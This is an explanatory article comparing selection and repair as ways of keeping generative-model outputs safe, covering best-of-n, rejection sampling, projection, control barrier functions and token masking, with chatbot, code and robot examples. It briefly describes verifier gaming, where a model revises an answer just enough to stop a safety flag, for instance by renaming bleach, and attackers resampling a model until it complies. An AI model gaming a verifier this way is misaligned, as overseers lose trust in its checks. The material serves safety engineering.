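# Selecting among candidate outputs or repairing a single output for safety

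## Two responses to an unsafe output

Generative models, which are programs that learn from many examples to produce new text, code or movement, will produce some unsafe outputs. Selection and repair are two ways to stop these outputs before they do harm. In selection, the system draws several outputs and releases one that passes a safety check. In repair, it changes a single output until it passes.

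Selection works only because generative models are random. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, draws one, and repeats until the answer is complete, so the same request can produce quite different answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

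A model's replies to the same request can vary in safety as well as style. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small language models (7 to 12 billion parameters), twenty times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. An automatic judge classified each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the twenty replies fell into more than one category. One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Larger models may be more consistent.

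Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movement. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that sampling such a model repeatedly also gives different behaviour for the same image and instruction, but that extra samples help only if the system can identify the best one.

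### Three examples

Futurism's *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar* describes a Reddit user who asked the chatbot how to clean some bins. It suggested a solution of hot water, dish soap and half a cup of vinegar, with "a few glugs of bleach" as an optional extra. The recipe would have been fine without the bleach, which gives off chlorine gas when mixed with an acid such as vinegar. Even low exposure to the gas irritates the eyes, nose and throat, and very high levels can kill, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*.

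That recipe reached the user unchecked. In a system that checks outputs before releasing them, the language model is the **generator**, which produces outputs, and the recipe is a **candidate**, a complete output that the system has drawn but not yet released. The **safe set** contains every output that meets the safety requirement in this situation, which here means every answer that wouldn't lead a reader to make poison gas. A **verifier** is the person, program or other model that judges a candidate.

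With selection, the system discards the recipe and requests another. The next candidate might use only soap and water, and if it passes, the system releases it unchanged. With repair, the system keeps the recipe but removes the bleach. The chatbot in the real case did something similar, though only after the user complained, when it offered to fix that section of its answer. Removing the vinegar instead would also have worked, and would have left the user with a different cleaning product. A repair therefore requires choosing what to keep, and it can leave behind text that no longer fits, such as a later line about rinsing off the bleach.

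The fault can also lie in how sentences combine. A reporter for WAKA's *What The Tech* asked several AI assistants how to clean mould. Most gave similar advice, such as using diluted bleach, but Amazon's Alexa Plus recommended bleach and water, then vinegar and a wire brush for stubborn patches. Bleach and vinegar together release toxic chlorine gas, but either step alone is ordinary advice, so a verifier that reads sentence by sentence would accept both.

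If no candidate passes or the repair fails, the system needs a **fallback**. For example, a chatbot can decline to give a recipe and send the user to the product label.

The second example is a program that looks up a customer's bank balance. The generator has written a line that pastes whatever the visitor typed straight into a database query:

```
query = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
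```

A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` in place of a name makes the condition true for every row, and the database returns everybody's balance. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of the query. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, according to the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. The programmer puts a question mark where the name should go and passes the name to the database separately, so the database treats it as data whatever it contains.

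Repairing this candidate means changing a line or two and leaving the rest of the program alone. Selection means drawing a whole new program in the hope that it uses the placeholder, which can take several tries. In *A.S.E*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 26 models fill in missing code in real web projects with known vulnerabilities. About 92 percent of the patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the best overall score, merged cleanly and passed basic checks. Only about 47 percent reduced the number of vulnerabilities that a static analyser found, and SQL injection was among the flaws the model often left in otherwise well-formed code. Current models are much better at programming, so these percentages are out of date, but code that works can still be insecure, and a newly drawn program can fail on either count.

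The small repair also has limits, because a placeholder can't stand for a table or column name. When user input determines such a name, OWASP recommends checking the input against a list of permitted values or redesigning the query. Either change may affect much more than one line. The fallback for code is to withhold it or pass it to a human reviewer.

In the third example, a robot arm is about to carry a part across a workbench while a person reaches over the same bench. Roboticists call the generator a policy and its outputs actions, and many current policies produce actions in short sequences called chunks. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a selection method in which the robot samples several short motions at every decision step, a verifier scores them, and the robot executes the best one. One of these motions might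 pass behind the person's hand. Repair would instead change the policy's proposed motion just enough to avoid the hand. One common form of repair is projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest action that passes the check.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, describes a safety layer that allows an action only if a robot arm could still come to a full stop before a person can enter its range. Otherwise the layer stops the arm. In another design from the survey, every plan ends with braking, so when no new candidate passes the check, the robot finishes its last approved plan and comes to rest.

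Real systems often combine these parts. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a proposer generates candidates, a learned model of the world ranks them by predicted risk, and a safety shield then filters them before the robot moves. The design deliberately separates proposing from judging, so the proposer has to include a good action among the candidates and the world model has to find it.

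### Training and refusal are different remedies

Developers can also train the generator to be safer, which raises the **safe fraction**, the probability that a single draw is in the safe set. Selection and repair leave the generator unchanged and act on its individual outputs.

Training alone usually doesn't guarantee safety. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) review methods that train a robot or other agent with a reward that includes safety. The agent usually learns safer behaviour, but the reward may omit a detail that matters, and the agent may later meet situations unlike any in its training. They recommend such methods where an unsafe action does no major damage. For a robot arm next to a person, they would also want a check on each action.

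The two approaches help each other. When a larger fraction of outputs is safe, fewer have to be discarded or repaired, and the results of checks can be used in training. The system in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* logs its successful verifier-guided runs and fine-tunes the policy on them. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, agents learned better when they received a small penalty each time the safety check intervened.

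Refusal means giving the user nothing, or only an explanation. It is the right response to some requests, but a poor one to the question about the bins, since the question was innocent and most of the answer was fine.

The source of a refusal also matters. A language model that has learned to refuse still samples its responses at random, so it may comply if an attacker asks again. Among cases where a model had complied with a harmful request at least once in twenty tries, Larsen estimated that half would take about two attempts or fewer. The attacker is doing selection with the check reversed, sampling until an output is unsafe. If the surrounding system instead refuses as a fallback after the candidates fail a check, the refusal doesn't depend on whether the model happens to sample one, though it does depend on the verifier.

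### Verifiers and their two errors

A verifier gives a **false pass** when it accepts an unsafe candidate and a **false alarm** when it rejects a safe one. For example, a crude filter that blocks any cleaning advice containing both "bleach" and "vinegar" would reject the sentence "never mix bleach with vinegar", which is a false alarm. It would accept a recipe that mixes the two but calls the bleach by its chemical name, sodium hypochlorite, which is a false pass.

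| Verifier | What it examines | How a false pass arises | How a false alarm arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate: a check that guarantees safety if its assumptions hold | A mathematical model of the situation | The model leaves something out, such as a person the camera missed | The safety margin rules out a motion that would have been fine |
| Test suite | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | No test tries a malicious name | A test accepts only one of several correct outputs |
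| Static analyser | Source code, without running it | The flaw matches none of its rules | Harmless code resembles a flaw |
| Classifier or reward model | Patterns learned from labelled examples | The danger looks unlike anything in the training data | A safety warning resembles a dangerous recipe |
| Language-model judge | The output, against written instructions | The output is wrong but plausible | The judge reads its instructions too strictly |

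Unlike other checks, certificates can be designed to err only by rejecting safe actions. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, the check overestimates the set of states an action could lead to and approves the action only if all of them are safe. It may therefore reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as its model covers everything the real system and its surroundings can do. Wan and colleagues discuss a robot safety filter whose proof applies to an exact mathematical function. The experiments used a neural network that approximates this function and skipped the step that would have extended the proof to the network, so the tested filter lacked the guarantee.

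For code, the choice of verifier can greatly change which programs are flagged as unsafe. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) ran several tools, including two sanitizers and a bounded model checker, on 8,918 C++ programs, most of them written by three open-weight language models. Sanitizers watch a program for memory errors and similar faults while it runs. A bounded model checker explores every path through a program up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. Among the programs that the sanitizers could run, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280, with only 120 programs flagged by both methods. This is partly because sanitizers check only the paths that the test inputs trigger, while the model checker also covers inputs that are not in the tests.

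The model checker also reached a verdict on only about 40 percent of all the programs. On most of the others, it timed out or couldn't parse the code. Rejecting programs that have no verdict produces false alarms, while accepting them lets some unsafe programs through.

Language-model judges are cheap and can assess almost any kind of output, but they're inconsistent. Lian and colleagues warn that their judgements change with the wording of the prompt, the version of the model and the randomness of its sampling. Larsen found 154 requests for which one model had produced exactly the same text five times, and for 9 of those requests the judge gave the identical copies different labels.

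Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Those judges were assessing correctness, and safety judges may not share mistakes to the same degree, but there's no obvious reason to expect their mistakes to be independent.

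After a false alarm, selection discards a good candidate and takes time to draw another, while repair edits a good output and may damage it. After a false pass, both methods release the unsafe output.

### What the comparison turns on

Three questions decide between the methods in any given setting.

The two responses can differ in **coherence**, meaning whether the result still works as a whole answer, program or movement. Selection seems to have an advantage because it releases a candidate exactly as the generator produced it, while repair inserts something new. This advantage is less clear for a robot, because its output is a long chain of short motions. Small errors in those motions compound and can carry the robot into unfamiliar states from which it struggles to recover, according to *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026). The paper also criticizes existing selection methods for judging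 each candidate only from the current camera view and ignoring the motion that came before. As a result, the sequence can be jerky even when each motion in it is smooth.

Both selection and repair can lead to **verifier gaming**, a rise in the verifier's score without a matching rise in real safety or quality. Selection can cause this without anyone intending it, because picking the highest-scoring of many candidates favours those the verifier overrates. Huang and colleagues show that on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answer rose at first and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while its score kept rising. In repair, a model that revises an answer using the verifier's feedback may find the smallest change that stops the answer from being flagged, such as replacing "bleach" with a brand name.

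The last is **residual risk**, the probability that a released or executed output is unsafe after all the checks. More effort doesn't reliably reduce it to zero. Iyengar shows that if a verifier accepts a fixed share of bad candidates, drawing more candidates raises the success rate only up to a ceiling. Repair produces a new output that no verifier has examined, so a system that checks only before the edit doesn't measure the risk that remains after it.

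## Selection: rejection sampling and best-of-n

**Rejection sampling** releases the first candidate that is good enough:

1. Draw one candidate from the generator.
2. Run the verifier on it.
3. If it passes, release it unchanged. If it fails, discard it and go back to step 1.

In practice the system also caps the number of draws and turns to its fallback when it reaches the cap.

**Best-of-n** collects a batch and releases the winner:

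1. Draw n candidates independently.
2. Score each one with the verifier.
3. Release the candidate with the highest score.

Rejection sampling requires judging whether each candidate is safe enough on its own, while best-of-n requires ranking candidates against each other. A verifier can be good at one of these tasks and useless at the other. Suppose a chatbot generates eight recipes for a bin cleaner and all eight mix bleach with vinegar. Rejection sampling releases none of them, but best-of-n still releases the top-ranked one, perhaps the recipe with the least bleach. To be safe, best-of-n also needs an absolute safety threshold.

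### A score with a meaningful zero

Unlike certificates and test suites, most reward models have no pass mark. Developers usually train them on people's choices between two responses. Adding 10 to every score would not change how well the model fits those choices, so a score of 3 does not indicate whether a response is acceptable.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix this by giving the labeller one more option, which is to reject every response on offer. In their model, a labeller picks response i with probability

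```
exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R_1) + ... + exp(R_J))
```

where R_i is the score of response i and the 1 stands for the option to reject everything, whose score is always zero. If a response scores above zero, a labeller who sees it alone is more likely to take it than to reject it. The zero point can also differ between requests, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer.

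Even with a meaningful zero, a fixed threshold gets weaker as the batch grows. Suppose the verifier wrongly scores 5 percent of bad candidates above zero. The best of 32 bad candidates then passes about 81 percent of the time, because only one of them needs a score above zero. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold with n. They collect scores from requests where the generator almost never produces anything acceptable, then set the threshold so that the best of n candidates passes it no more often than a single candidate scores above zero. In the example, only the top 0.16 percent of bad candidates would pass. In their experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for 4 candidates to 0.75 for 32.

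The experiment was small, using a language model with 270 million parameters to continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for the human labellers, and positive continuations counted as acceptable. Best-of-32 with a threshold of zero produced 210 false passes. The raised threshold, which the system applied after 16 candidates and again after 32 if necessary, cut them to 63. However, it also cut the share of acceptable winners that the system released from 95.4 to 65.7 percent, so the system used the fallback far more often. The calibration also relies on the reward model itself to identify hard requests, so a request where the model overrates many bad replies wouldn't count as hard.

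With a threshold, a system can check all the candidates first and rank only those that pass. Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), in *Certify, Then Select*, build a robot controller this way. They prove that if the certificate's assumptions hold, a motion with a valid certificate is safe however bad the ranking is. Ranking errors can then reduce only the quality of the chosen motion.

### How far selection moves the output

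Rejection sampling has a simple effect on the generator's distribution. Assume an exact check, meaning one that accepts every safe candidate and no unsafe one. Write π(y) for the probability that one draw produces the output y, and β for the safe fraction. The system releases a safe output y on draw k if the first k − 1 draws all fail and the next one is y. Adding up over all k gives

```
π(y) × [1 + (1 − β) + (1 − β)² + ...] = π(y) / β
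```

Rejection sampling removes the unsafe outputs and makes every safe output 1/β times as likely as before, so the proportions among the safe outputs don't change. If the chatbot suggests soap three times as often as baking soda, it still does so after rejection sampling. The released output therefore follows the generator's distribution restricted to the safe set.

The usual measure of how far a method has moved the distribution is **relative entropy**, also known as KL divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the outputs the system releases. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means no change. People want it small because a small value implies that the model largely keeps its original capabilities (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). For rejection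 sampling the ratio is 1/β for every released output, so the relative entropy is log(1/β).

Moroncelli and Roveda prove that no method that releases only safe outputs can stay closer to the generator than the restricted distribution does. The distance from the generator to any such method is log(1/β) plus the distance between that method and the restricted distribution. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only for the restricted distribution itself. Any method that releases only safe outputs is therefore at least log(1/β) from the generator, and any further distance comes from preferring some safe outputs to others.

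If the verifier is imperfect, the same formulas describe the accepted outputs rather than the safe ones, and β is the probability that the verifier accepts a draw. Selection makes an unsafe output that the verifier always accepts more likely by the same factor as the safe ones.

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the generator, because it can release y only if y appears in the batch, and the chance of that is at most n times π(y). The relative entropy is therefore at most log n. Both bounds hold for every scoring rule. If a generator gives out a recipe for poison gas once in a million answers, best-of-8 does so at most eight times in a million, however badly the verifier ranks the candidates. The bound gives much less protection when unsafe outputs are common, and it also limits how much more likely best-of-n can make excellent outputs.

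Beirami and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the KL divergence from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 8 this is 1.20 nats, against 2.08 for log n. The formula comes from ranking all possible outputs by score and giving each draw its percentile u, between 0 and 1. The percentile of a single draw is uniform, while the highest of n percentiles has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula exactly. Real outputs are discrete, which can only reduce the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound.

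The proof assumes independent draws, a finite number of possible outputs and no two outputs with the same score. Earlier papers treated the formula as the exact distance, but it can be far too high. For a generator with two equally likely outputs, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The formula is close to the true distance when a batch rarely contains the same output twice, as with long texts. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at about 20 draws. They report that a later paper by Mroueh, *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extends the bound to continuous outputs, such as most robot actions.

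Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-n with drawing until a score passes a threshold. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen output scores higher than a fresh draw, with ties counting half. If outputs rarely repeat, best-of-5 wins about 83 percent of the time at a distance of 0.81 nats from the original model. Drawing until a candidate scores in the top 40 percent wins 80 percent of the time at 0.92 nats. Best-of-5 therefore wins more often while staying closer to the original model, but it takes twice as many draws on average. Raising the threshold to the top 20 percent brings the threshold method to an average of five draws as well, and it then wins 90 percent of the time at 1.61 nats.

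This doesn't contradict the result that rejection sampling is the closest safe method. Rejection sampling meets a fixed requirement with the least distance, while best-of-n gives a better tradeoff between average score and distance. A win rate measured by the verifier's own scores matters only if those scores are good. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, stress this dependence and analyse a softened best-of-n that doesn't always release the highest-scoring output.

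### An example with eight draws

Suppose the safe fraction is β = 0.4 and the check is exact. Rejection sampling needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 draws on average. If the system stops after at most eight draws, the average falls to 2.46. Best-of-8 always takes eight draws, but it can make them in parallel.

The **availability**, the probability that the batch contains at least one safe candidate, is 1 − (1 − β)^n. With β = 0.4 and n = 8, this is 1 − 0.6^8 = 0.983. In the other 1.7 percent of cases, no selection method can find a safe candidate, so the system needs its fallback.

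The order of checking and ranking makes a large difference here. If the system checks all eight candidates and then ranks the safe ones, it has something to release 98.3 percent of the time. If it ranks first and checks only the winner, and the ranking is unrelated to safety, the winner is no safer than a random draw and passes only 40 percent of the time.

When the batch does contain a safe candidate, the distance from the generator depends on how the system chooses among the safe ones:

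- Taking the first safe candidate gives log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats, the minimum.
- Ranking them by a fixed score gives about 1.28 nats, if outputs never repeat or tie.
- No rule at all can exceed log(8/0.983) = 2.10 nats.

The ceiling is slightly above log 8 because it leaves out the batches with no safe candidate, which makes every remaining outcome a little more likely. A batch with at least one safe candidate contains 3.25 on average. The gap between 0.92 and 2.10 is log 3.25, or 1.18, which is the furthest that choosing among those safe candidates can move the output.

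### What selection cannot do

The example is comfortable because 40 percent of draws are safe. The figures get worse quickly as the safe fraction falls:

| Safe fraction β | Average draws until a safe one | Availability with 8 draws | Draws for 99% availability | Minimum distance in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | over 0.9999 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.983 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.570 | 44 | 2.30 |
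| 0.01 | 100 | 0.077 | 459 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.008 | 4,603 | 6.91 |

The expected number of draws is 1/β and the distance is log(1/β). Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* that the number of draws therefore grows exponentially with the distance. Each extra nat multiplies it by about 2.7.

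If the safe fraction is zero, no number of draws is enough. Moroncelli and Roveda list among the limits of their method that selection can't create behaviour the generator never samples. A chatbot that has never learned that bleach and vinegar react may keep producing variations of a recipe that mixes them. Repair can produce an output that the generator wouldn't, for example by deleting the bleach.

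An average safe fraction can hide this problem. Suppose half of all requests have a safe fraction of 0.8 and the other half have zero. The average is 0.4, as in the example, but eight draws produce a safe candidate for only about half the requests, rather than 98 percent. Developers who want to predict availability therefore need to estimate β for each kind of request, most importantly the hard ones.

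Candidates can also be too similar. If all the safe ones are equally good, ranking them gains nothing, however accurate the verifier is. Moroncelli and Roveda show that ranking improves the average result over taking the first safe candidate by at most σ times the square root of (nβ − availability)/2, where σ is the standard deviation of quality among the safe candidates. In the example this comes to about 1.05σ. One of their robot policies, using only camera images, proposed safe motions so alike that choosing the best of eight gained almost nothing. Raising the temperature would make candidates more varied, but it would also change the generator, and with it the safe fraction.

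When most complete outputs fail, it can take less computation to check them while the generator is still writing. Lipkin and colleagues compared the two approaches with Llama 3.1 8B, a small, now old language model. One task was to state the goal of a block-stacking problem in a formal planning language. A single unchecked draft was right 3 percent of the time. Drawing ten complete drafts and discarding the invalid ones raised this to 21 percent. A method that checked each word fragment as the model wrote, and moved computation towards the more promising of five drafts, reached 53 percent. On database queries, where a single draft was already right 53 percent of the time, the two methods scored almost the same, at 60 and 61 percent.

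A system that checks early but only blocks the next forbidden fragment can leave the model with no good way to continue. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which no word may exceed five letters. A model that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has broken no rule so far, but it can't complete "mortgage" within the limit. Their method corrects for this by giving less weight to drafts that have few permitted continuations. The method also needs a verifier that can judge an unfinished output, which is feasible for grammar but harder for a cleaning recipe that becomes dangerous only with its last ingredient.

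### Feeding good outputs back

Best-of-n draws every candidate from the same distribution, even after the verifier has found an excellent answer. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* that this wastes draws under a particular model of how language models work.

They assume that the training text came from several sources, such as careful and careless writers, and that each training example contains several answers from the same source. A model trained on such text behaves like a mixture of these sources, so when it is given only a question, it sometimes answers like a careful writer and sometimes like a careless one. If the prompt also includes some careful answers, the model infers that the source is a careful writer and continues in that style.

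Best-of-n keeps sampling from the full mixture, so it needs enough draws to find an answer that may be rare there. Yu and colleagues prove a minimum number of draws for any method that samples only from the original question. They then show that the corresponding minimum is lower for methods that may put earlier answers into the context, whenever the sources differ. A lower minimum doesn't guarantee that any method reaches it, so they also analyse an algorithm, **reward-filtered sequential best-of-n**:

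1. Start with the question alone as the context.
2. Draw an answer and score it.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, add the answer to the context. Otherwise leave the context as it was.
4. Repeat until there are n answers, then release the one with the highest score.

A hypothetical example shows how many draws this can save. Suppose one source in ten is careful. Half of the careful source's answers pass the threshold and a tenth are excellent, while only 1 percent of the other sources' answers pass and none are excellent. Best-of-n finds an excellent answer once in 100 draws. The sequential method needs about 17 draws to find an answer that passes, which raises the probability of the careful source from 10 to about 85 percent. It then needs about 12 more draws to find an excellent answer, for a total of about 29.

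The proof depends on strong assumptions. It requires every answer above the threshold to be clearly more probable under the best source than under any other, because otherwise the method can't identify the source from a high score. It also treats the score as the true measure of quality. On easy questions the method has no proven advantage over best-of-n, which succeeds before enough good examples have accumulated. The method is useful when the goal is an answer that is better than merely acceptable. If any safe answer will do, the search ends with the first one that passes, so there is nothing to speed up.

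Yu and colleagues tested the method on four sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, using two small Qwen3 models. It was consistently more accurate than best-of-n for the same number of answers, although on three of the five sets the other methods caught up as the number grew. It also beat a version that kept the three highest-scoring answers whatever their scores, especially when few answers were drawn. On a hard problem the top three may all be wrong, and putting them in the context encourages the model to produce more like them. An absolute threshold avoids this by keeping no answers when none scores high enough. On one set of 500 problems, no answer passed the threshold for 26 of them, and for those the method was the same as best-of-n.

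The method lies between selection and rewriting. Like selection, it releases a complete draw unchanged, but the model generates that draw with earlier answers in its context. In the main experiments, the prompt included a warning that the earlier solutions might contain errors and an instruction to criticise them before writing a corrected one, which is very close to asking for a rewrite. The advantage remained under a more neutral prompt that presented the earlier answers only as extra context, so the request for criticism doesn't explain all of it.

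Feeding outputs back also removes some of the guarantees of plain selection. The draws are no longer independent, so the availability formula doesn't apply, and an output can become more than n times as likely as it was under the original question. In the made-up case, excellent answers become over eight times as likely on each later draw. If a harmful answer passes the verifier and enters the context, similar harmful answers can also become more likely.

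## Repair: replacement, projection and rewriting

Selection can release only outputs that the generator already produces. When safe outputs are rare or absent, the system has to change the generator's output. Robotics defines these changes most exactly, because an action is a list of numbers and a program can measure the distance between the original action and the changed one.

### Three ways to keep a robot's actions safe

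Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods that put a certificate between a learning agent and its surroundings into three kinds.

**Replacement** checks the proposed action against the certificate and, if it fails, executes another action that passes. The substitute can come from a backup controller, such as one that brakes, or be drawn at random from all the actions that pass. It may not resemble the proposed action.

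**Projection** executes the approved action that is closest to the proposal. Given a proposal a, it solves

```
minimise    distance(a, a')
subject to  a' passes the check
```

**Masking** removes every option that fails the certificate's check before the policy makes a proposal, and the policy chooses among the rest. With a short list of possible actions, masking divides the probability of each remaining action by the total probability of all remaining actions. This is the formula π(y)/β for rejection sampling, so masking a single choice gives the same result as rejection sampling without discarding any draws. However, the system has to check every option in advance.

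That isn't possible when actions vary continuously, so Krasowski and colleagues proposed scaling the whole range of actions down to the approved range. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the certificate approves −0.5 to 0.5, a proposal of 0.4 becomes 0.2, even though 0.4 was already safe. The method requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, so it can't handle an obstacle in the middle.

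Of the three, only projection is always a repair, because its result depends on the faulty proposal. Replacement by a backup action is a fallback, because it discards the proposal. Masking a single choice leaves nothing to repair. Under these definitions, some methods that Krasowski and colleagues classify as replacement belong in other categories. In a 2018 method by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent ranks several actions and the system executes the highest-ranked safe one, which is selection. A 2021 method by Shao and colleagues samples actions near the unsafe proposal and executes the closest safe one, which is an approximate projection.

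Krasowski and colleagues also ran an early comparison of the three kinds in simulation. The tasks were to balance a pendulum upright and to hold a drone steady against random disturbances. They trained agents ten times with each of five learning algorithms. All three kinds prevented every safety violation, while unprotected agents still committed some after learning had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest reward on average and intervened least often.

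Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimisation without a solution. It also moved actions to the edge of the approved set, which tended to leave few approved actions at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could nearly trap the agent. Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless the developer already has a suitable mathematical description of the safe set.

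This result is weak evidence about filtering a finished policy. The agents learned with the safety method in place, and random replacement gave them extra exploration, which has no value after training. Both tasks also had a single target state, so the agents never had to choose between two different good plans.

### Control barrier functions

Projection needs a description of safety that a computer can optimise over many times a second. A **control barrier function**, h, is a common one. It measures the safety margin: it is positive in safe states and zero at the edge. For a robot hand near a person, h could be the distance between them minus 20 centimetres. In its simplest form, the rule for choosing actions is

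```
rate of change of h  ≥  −k × h
```

where k is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

Suppose k is 2 per second and the margin is 0.1 metres. The hand may then approach the person at no more than 0.2 metres per second. If the policy proposes moving towards the person at 0.5 and sideways at 0.3, the system solves

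```
minimise    (u − 0.5)² + (v − 0.3)²
subject to  u ≤ 0.2
```

where u is the speed towards the person and v the sideways speed. The answer is u = 0.2 and v = 0.3, which slows the approach and leaves the sideways motion alone. A problem of this kind, with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints, is called a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones very quickly. The constraint is linear only if the action enters the robot's equations of motion linearly.

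If the person moves towards the hand at 0.3 metres per second, the limit becomes u ≤ −0.1, and the hand has to retreat. If it can't retreat that fast, the program has no solution and the system needs its fallback.

Finding h is the hard part. The distance to the person works as h for a robot that can change speed instantly, but a heavy arm also needs a margin for its stopping distance. Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles make a suitable function especially hard to find. A common alternative is to check several steps ahead and accept an action only if some sequence of later actions leads to a set of states where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

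### An example in one dimension

Suppose a policy steers a cart past a pillar. The cart passes about 1 metre to the left of the pillar's centre (−1) with probability 0.4, or about 1 metre to the right (+1) with probability 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in each case. Oil then spills on the floor between 0.5 and 1.5, and the verifier rejects any position in that interval.

Nearly every draw on the right is now unsafe. Projection moves each unsafe draw to the closer edge, 0.5 for draws below 1 and 1.5 for draws above 1. The cart then passes near −1 in 40 percent of cases, at exactly 0.5 in 30 percent and at exactly 1.5 in 30 percent. Both edges are five standard deviations from +1, so the policy itself would reach either less than once in a million draws.

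Selection draws again until the cart passes on the left. Each draw has a 0.4 probability of being safe, as in the earlier example with eight draws, so selection takes 2.5 draws on average. The resulting distribution has a relative entropy of 0.92 nats with respect to the original policy, the minimum for any safe method. For projection, the relative entropy is infinite because the probability of choosing exactly 0.5 is zero under the original policy and 0.3 after projection.

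| Method | Where the cart goes instead of about +1 | Average sideways shift | Does the policy normally go there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | About −1 | 2.0 m | Yes |
| Projection | 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.4 m | No |
| Replacement by a random safe position between −2 and 2 | Anywhere outside the oil | 1.6 m | About one time in five |
| Replacement by a backup action | It stops | None | No |

Whether the new position is dangerous depends on what the verifier leaves out. If the pillar extends to 0.6, a cart at 0.5 hits it. The policy had learned to keep clear of the pillar, but the verifier checks only for the oil, so it gives a false pass. Krasowski and colleagues suggest making projection more robust by aiming for a point slightly inside the permitted area, but that would move the cart further into the pillar. If the pillar is narrow, 0.5 is a safe place to pass.

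Leaving the generator's distribution is therefore a warning sign, but it isn't harmful in itself. Relative entropy can also be large when the edits are small. Suppose the oil covers only 0.5 to 0.95. About 31 percent of the right-hand draws land in it, and projection moves them by 6 centimetres on average, to a position very close to where the cart often goes anyway. The relative entropy is still infinite, because projection gives the exact position 0.95 a positive probability.

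The two measures can rank the methods in opposite orders. In the original example, selection changes the probabilities least, but projection moves the cart least. If the cart has already begun to steer right, a sudden switch to the left could be more disruptive.

### Token masking as step-by-step repair

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When an output has to follow a formal grammar, as program code does, a parser can often identify which tokens can't come next. Token masking sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero and scales up the rest. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that masking makes a forbidden continuation impossible, whereas prompting and fine-tuning only make it less likely.

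The guarantee covers only the program's form, so the program may still do the wrong thing, and the model may never finish writing it. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that keeps opening brackets, each one permitted, until it reaches the length limit without closing any. They prevent this with a stricter mask that also blocks any token after which no valid ending would fit within the limit.

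Masking gives the same distribution as rejection sampling for a single token, but not for a whole text. When the next token would break a rule, the system changes only that token and keeps everything before it. Masking is therefore a local repair, repeated at each step.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with an example adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). A model writes five binary digits, and all 32 strings are equally likely. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1, but only one that starts with 0, which is 00000. Rejection sampling therefore gives each of the 17 valid strings a probability of 1/17.

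With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, because both digits are permitted at that point. After a 0, the mask forces every later digit to be 0. The string 00000 therefore has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17, and each of the others has 1/32. In effect, masking turns all 16 strings that start with 0 into 00000, much as projection concentrates the cart's unsafe positions on the edges of the oil. The masked distribution is 1.39 nats from the original model, compared with 0.63 for rejection sampling.

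An exact correction has to look ahead. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the rule as a theorem. Write H for the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from a given beginning, ends with a valid output. The correct probability of the next token v is then

```
p(v | text so far) × H(text so far + v) / H(text so far)
```

In the example, H is 17/32 at the start, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The correct probability of starting with 0 is 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. Masking removes a token if H is zero after it and otherwise keeps it, regardless of how large H is.

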